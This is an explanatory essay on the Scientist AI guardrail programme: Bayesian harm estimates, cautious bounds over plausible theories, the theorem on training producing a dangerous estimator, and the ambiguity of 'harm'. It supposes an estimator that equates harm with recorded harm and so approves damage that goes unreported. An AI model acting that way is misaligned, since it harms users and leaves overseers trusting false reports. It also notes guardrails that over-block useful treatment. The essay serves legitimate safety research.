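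Suppose a manufacturer, a newspaper and a health website all say that a new drug is safe for the liver. Call this claim p and give it a prior probability of 0.5. Each source calls a safe drug safe 90% of the time and an unsafe drug safe 30% of the time. One source's report therefore multiplies the odds of p (the probability that p is true divided by the probability that it is false) by 0.9/0.3 = 3.

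A laboratory then tests the drug and finds signs of liver damage. The test gives this result for 10% of safe drugs and 80% of unsafe ones, so it multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.8 = 1/8. The final probability depends on whether the sources reached their views separately:

| Evidence so far | Probability of p if the sources are independent | Probability of p if two copied the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
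| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Three claims that the drug is safe | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Three claims and the test result | 0.77 | 0.27 |

If the newspaper and the website copied the manufacturer, their claims add no evidence, and one measurement outweighs all three claims. If the estimator starts with even odds on copying, the final probability that the drug is safe (p) is 0.38, and the probability of copying rises to 0.78. If the generator never mentions copying and the estimator treats the claims as independent, the probability of p is 0.77. This is about twice what it should be, even though every statement in the explanation could look reasonable.

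Another website might always reprint the manufacturer's statements. The probability that it will call the drug safe is then close to 1, even if the probability that the drug is safe is 0.27. A base model continuing the website's article should predict "safe", since its loss would otherwise be higher. The Scientist AI has separate statements for whether the website will call the drug safe and whether the drug is safe, so it can give both probabilities.

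The example assumes that the estimator has accurate values for the reliability of the sources and the test. It could learn these values from other drugs for which it has both claims and measurements. If it had only claims, it could not distinguish sources that are usually right from sources that are all wrong in the same way.

### The guardrail

The simplest guardrail blocks an action if the estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold C. Harm here is an event H that the designers describe in words.

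The 2026 version compares two interventions, releasing an answer q and withholding it:

Δ = max{0, logit Q(H | c, do(release q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(withhold))}, where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p))

Here c is the context, and "do" marks something the system does rather than observes. The guardrail withholds the answer if Δ is at least α, a limit the designers choose. If releasing dosage advice would raise the risk of harm from 2% to 20%, Δ is about 2.5. An increase from 0.01% to 0.12% gives about the same Δ, because Δ depends only on how many times larger the odds become.

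The rule assumes that withholding an answer is safe. Withholding one is unsafe for a patient who urgently needs an antidote, and Bengio and colleagues say that such cases require a separate analysis.

The comparison with withholding resembles the counterfactual account of harm, but it compares two probabilities, not two outcomes for the same person. If H is "the patient dies", the two treatments with an 80% recovery rate get the same score, although one kills patients who would have recovered. To tell them apart, the designers would have to include the comparison of outcomes in H.

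### A bound on the true probability of harm

An estimate that averages over theories can be too low. Suppose the four most plausible theories about a drug are these, and the true one is the third:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Probability of harm according to the theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

The weighted average is 0.06, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.10 would allow the drug, even though the true risk is 0.40. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose using the theory that predicts the highest risk among those that are still plausible.

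To decide which theories are plausible, the method ranks them by their probability given the data. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the total for itself and all the theories above it. (This α is different from the guardrail's limit.) With α = 0.05, the method keeps the first three theories and drops the fourth, whose probability of 0.02 is less than 0.05 × 1. The highest estimate of harm among the remaining theories is 0.40, so the guardrail blocks the drug.

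The theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at all times and in every context x:

P(H | x, τ*, D) ≤ the largest P(H | x, τ, D) among the theories τ that remain

Here τ* is the true theory. The result has these assumptions:

- The theories form a finite or countable list that includes τ*.
- The prior probability of τ* is above zero, and α is less than δ times that prior.
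- The system uses the exact probabilities of the theories given the data.

The observations don't have to be independent. A second theorem does require independent observations from one fixed distribution, and no two theories may predict the same distribution. After enough data, only one theory needs to be checked, the one with the highest product of its own probability and the probability it gives to harm. The theorem does not give the amount of data needed.

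The condition on α can require a very small value. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio suggests a prior that halves with every extra bit needed to describe a theory. A true theory of only 100 bits would then have a prior of about 10⁻³⁰, and α would have to be smaller still. With α that small, so many theories could remain that, for almost any action, at least one would predict harm.

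A small experiment shows the trade-off. In each of 10,000 episodes, an agent chose among ten options for up to 25 steps and tried to earn high rewards, but a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the episode. The agent had 1,024 theories about the rewards, one of which was true. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent caused few explosions but earned little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the average.

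With a threshold of 0.10, even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions, since 25 actions that each have a 10% risk of causing one carry a 93% risk of at least one. The experiment also gave the system an exact definition of harm and a list of theories that included the true one, neither of which a system that learned from text would have.

### Whether training could produce a dangerous estimator

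The 2026 paper reports no experiments. It makes one argument about accuracy and another about safety. The training loss is lowest only when every answer matches the posterior, the probability that follows from the prior and the data. If training converges, the estimator will therefore rarely give a confident answer where the posterior is uncertain. But the posterior itself can be wrong if the data are poor.

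Most questions about harm have uncertain answers. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about the project, Bengio suggests turning these questions into claims about probabilities. For example, "the posterior probability of harm is below 0.01" is either true or false once the prior and the data are fixed.

The safety argument concerns estimators that training might produce before it reaches the minimum. Bengio and colleagues call an estimator dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit. They prove that:

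P(training produces a dangerous estimator) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

When randomly initialised networks are grouped by their loss, R_shell is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. C_bad is an upper limit on how much training can multiply that share. The bound follows directly from these definitions, so the substantive claim is that both numbers are small.

For R_shell, they give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require 100 mistaken approvals per user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of estimators would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. For C_bad, they argue that there is no reason to expect training to favour dangerous estimators, because it never adjusts the network based on the consequences of releasing an answer.

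They offer the calculation only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But one misunderstanding could cause thousands of mistakes at once. An estimator that took "harm" to mean "recorded harm" would approve every reply whose damage goes unreported. Bengio and colleagues answer that such a misreading would conflict with paraphrases and other evidence, which would raise the loss, and that any link between the training signal and danger would have to be accidental. For this misreading, however, the link would be easy to explain, because most of the training data are records.

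### What "harm" means in the query

The guardrail is useful only if the estimator interprets H as its designers intended. LawZero argues that people's use of the same words in many contexts constrains what the estimator can take them to mean. For example, its reading of "the dose harmed her" has to fit the sentence's translations, the remark "she would have been better off without it", her blood tests and the hospital's denial. A hidden second meaning would make the data harder to compress, because the estimator would need exceptions wherever that meaning didn't fit.

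Ordinary usage is a good argument against some misreadings of "harm". People often write that a harm went unnoticed for years, or that a company concealed it. These sentences would make no sense if the word meant "recorded harm", so an estimator that used it consistently would have to distinguish harm from recorded harm.

Consistent usage may not produce the right answer in a particular case. An estimator could assign a high probability to the claim that harm sometimes goes unnoticed and still give the same answer as a careful chart reader about the patient whose blood sample was swapped. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to explain the data better than opinions do, since beliefs usually have causes in the world and one fact can explain claims by many people. That is plausible for a drug's effect on the liver, but physicians' shared belief in bloodletting explains the praise for it better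 than any success of the treatment does.

When an audience member asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio named the risk that a latent variable's meaning would drift. He has arguments that it should not, but said he could not completely rule it out, and suggested checking the meanings against those of an ordinary language model. This check would detect an estimator that used "harm" in a strange way, but might miss one that used the word normally and repeated people's mistakes. The 2026 paper also proposes comparing the answers to "p" and "someone said p", and testing whether answers stay the same when the question is paraphrased or translated.

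Even people who use the word correctly mean different things by it. LawZero wants the estimator to keep every reasonable interpretation open and treat the ambiguity as uncertainty. Suppose it considers three meanings for a course of chemotherapy that makes a patient ill but will probably save her life:

| Meaning of "harm" | Probability of the meaning | Probability of harm in that sense |
|---|---|---|
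| Injury | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Being worse off overall | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Wrongdoing | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The average is about 0.50 and the most cautious reading gives 0.95, so a strict guardrail would block the treatment either way. Designers could avoid this by asking whether she will be worse off in a year than she would be without treatment. But they would then have chosen the default themselves, because no amount of data about word use can determine it.

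Bengio and colleagues accept that people must choose H, and call this a very difficult normative question. They claim accuracy only for statements with a definite truth value, and do not promise that the system will converge on moral truths. Suppose two doctors agree on every fact about a patient who is alive but in constant pain, but disagree about whether the treatment harmed her. There may then be no p for the system to estimate.

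A further question is whether the system would model her pain. *AI and World Models* (2026) notes that an earlier account of the Scientist AI did not define the scope of its world model, which may include people's minds and social lives. The 2026 paper does include statements about thoughts and intentions. Nobody can directly observe whether these statements are true, so the estimator must infer their probability.

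### Causes without experiments

Critics object that a system that only learns associations cannot discover causes. If patients who get more blood tests also bleed more often, the tests might cause bleeding, or doctors might order them because they suspect a bleed. A system that never acts cannot find out which by stopping the tests.

Bengio grants that even unlimited observations can fit several causal models, and he argues that ordinary training tends to settle on one and ignore the rest. He would keep them all and reject an action if any plausible one predicts major harm. The data also include the results of other people's experiments, such as randomised trials, and the order of events and the causal language people use give further clues. A system can therefore learn a good deal about causes without running experiments itself, provided that someone has run the relevant ones.

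Even a trial may not be enough to establish whether a treatment causes harm. No trial can separate the two earlier models of a treatment, one in which it affects nobody and one in which it kills half of the patients and saves the other half. The theorem for independent observations excludes such pairs because it requires every theory to predict a different distribution, but the other theorem allows them. If both models start out equally probable, they stay so however much data arrives. The cautious rule then puts the risk of harm at 50%, so the guardrail would block even a treatment that has no effect.

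### Few verified cases of harm

Nobody can measure how a patient would have done on another dose, so "the dose harmed her" will almost always appear in the data as something a coroner, a lawyer or a relative said, rather than as a factual observation. These people often disagree.

Bengio replies that the system should not depend on labelled examples of harm, because a network could too easily overfit them. He wants it to consider all the interpretations that human culture supports, perhaps after people have described the harm they care about in a document such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The estimator would also be trained on unconfirmed statements throughout, since it must estimate whether each claim it reads is true.

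This reply deals with the shortage of training labels, but researchers would still need verified cases to test the estimator. The most useful cases would be ones where the first accounts were wrong and better evidence came later, such as a death that a hospital called natural until an autopsy found an overdose. Researchers could give the estimator only the early records and check whether it assigned more probability to harm than the staff's account suggested.

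Bengio and colleagues (2024) describe how a failure could arise if the system did treat records of harm as observations. Under one theory, the harm variable registers actual harm, and under another it registers recorded harm. While the records are accurate, both theories predict the same data, so their relative probability doesn't change. Once a record is wrong, the data favour the theory about recorded harm. If α is small enough, both theories will probably remain under consideration until the first such failure. A guardrail could block that failure if tampering with records also counted as harm under the theory of actual harm.

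Contextualization is meant to avoid this by treating a record of "no harm" as a claim that may be false. The estimator can then attribute a false record to an error or a lie without changing what counts as harm. To favor that explanation in a particular case, it needs evidence from outside the record, such as a pharmacy log, a second blood test or a nurse's account.
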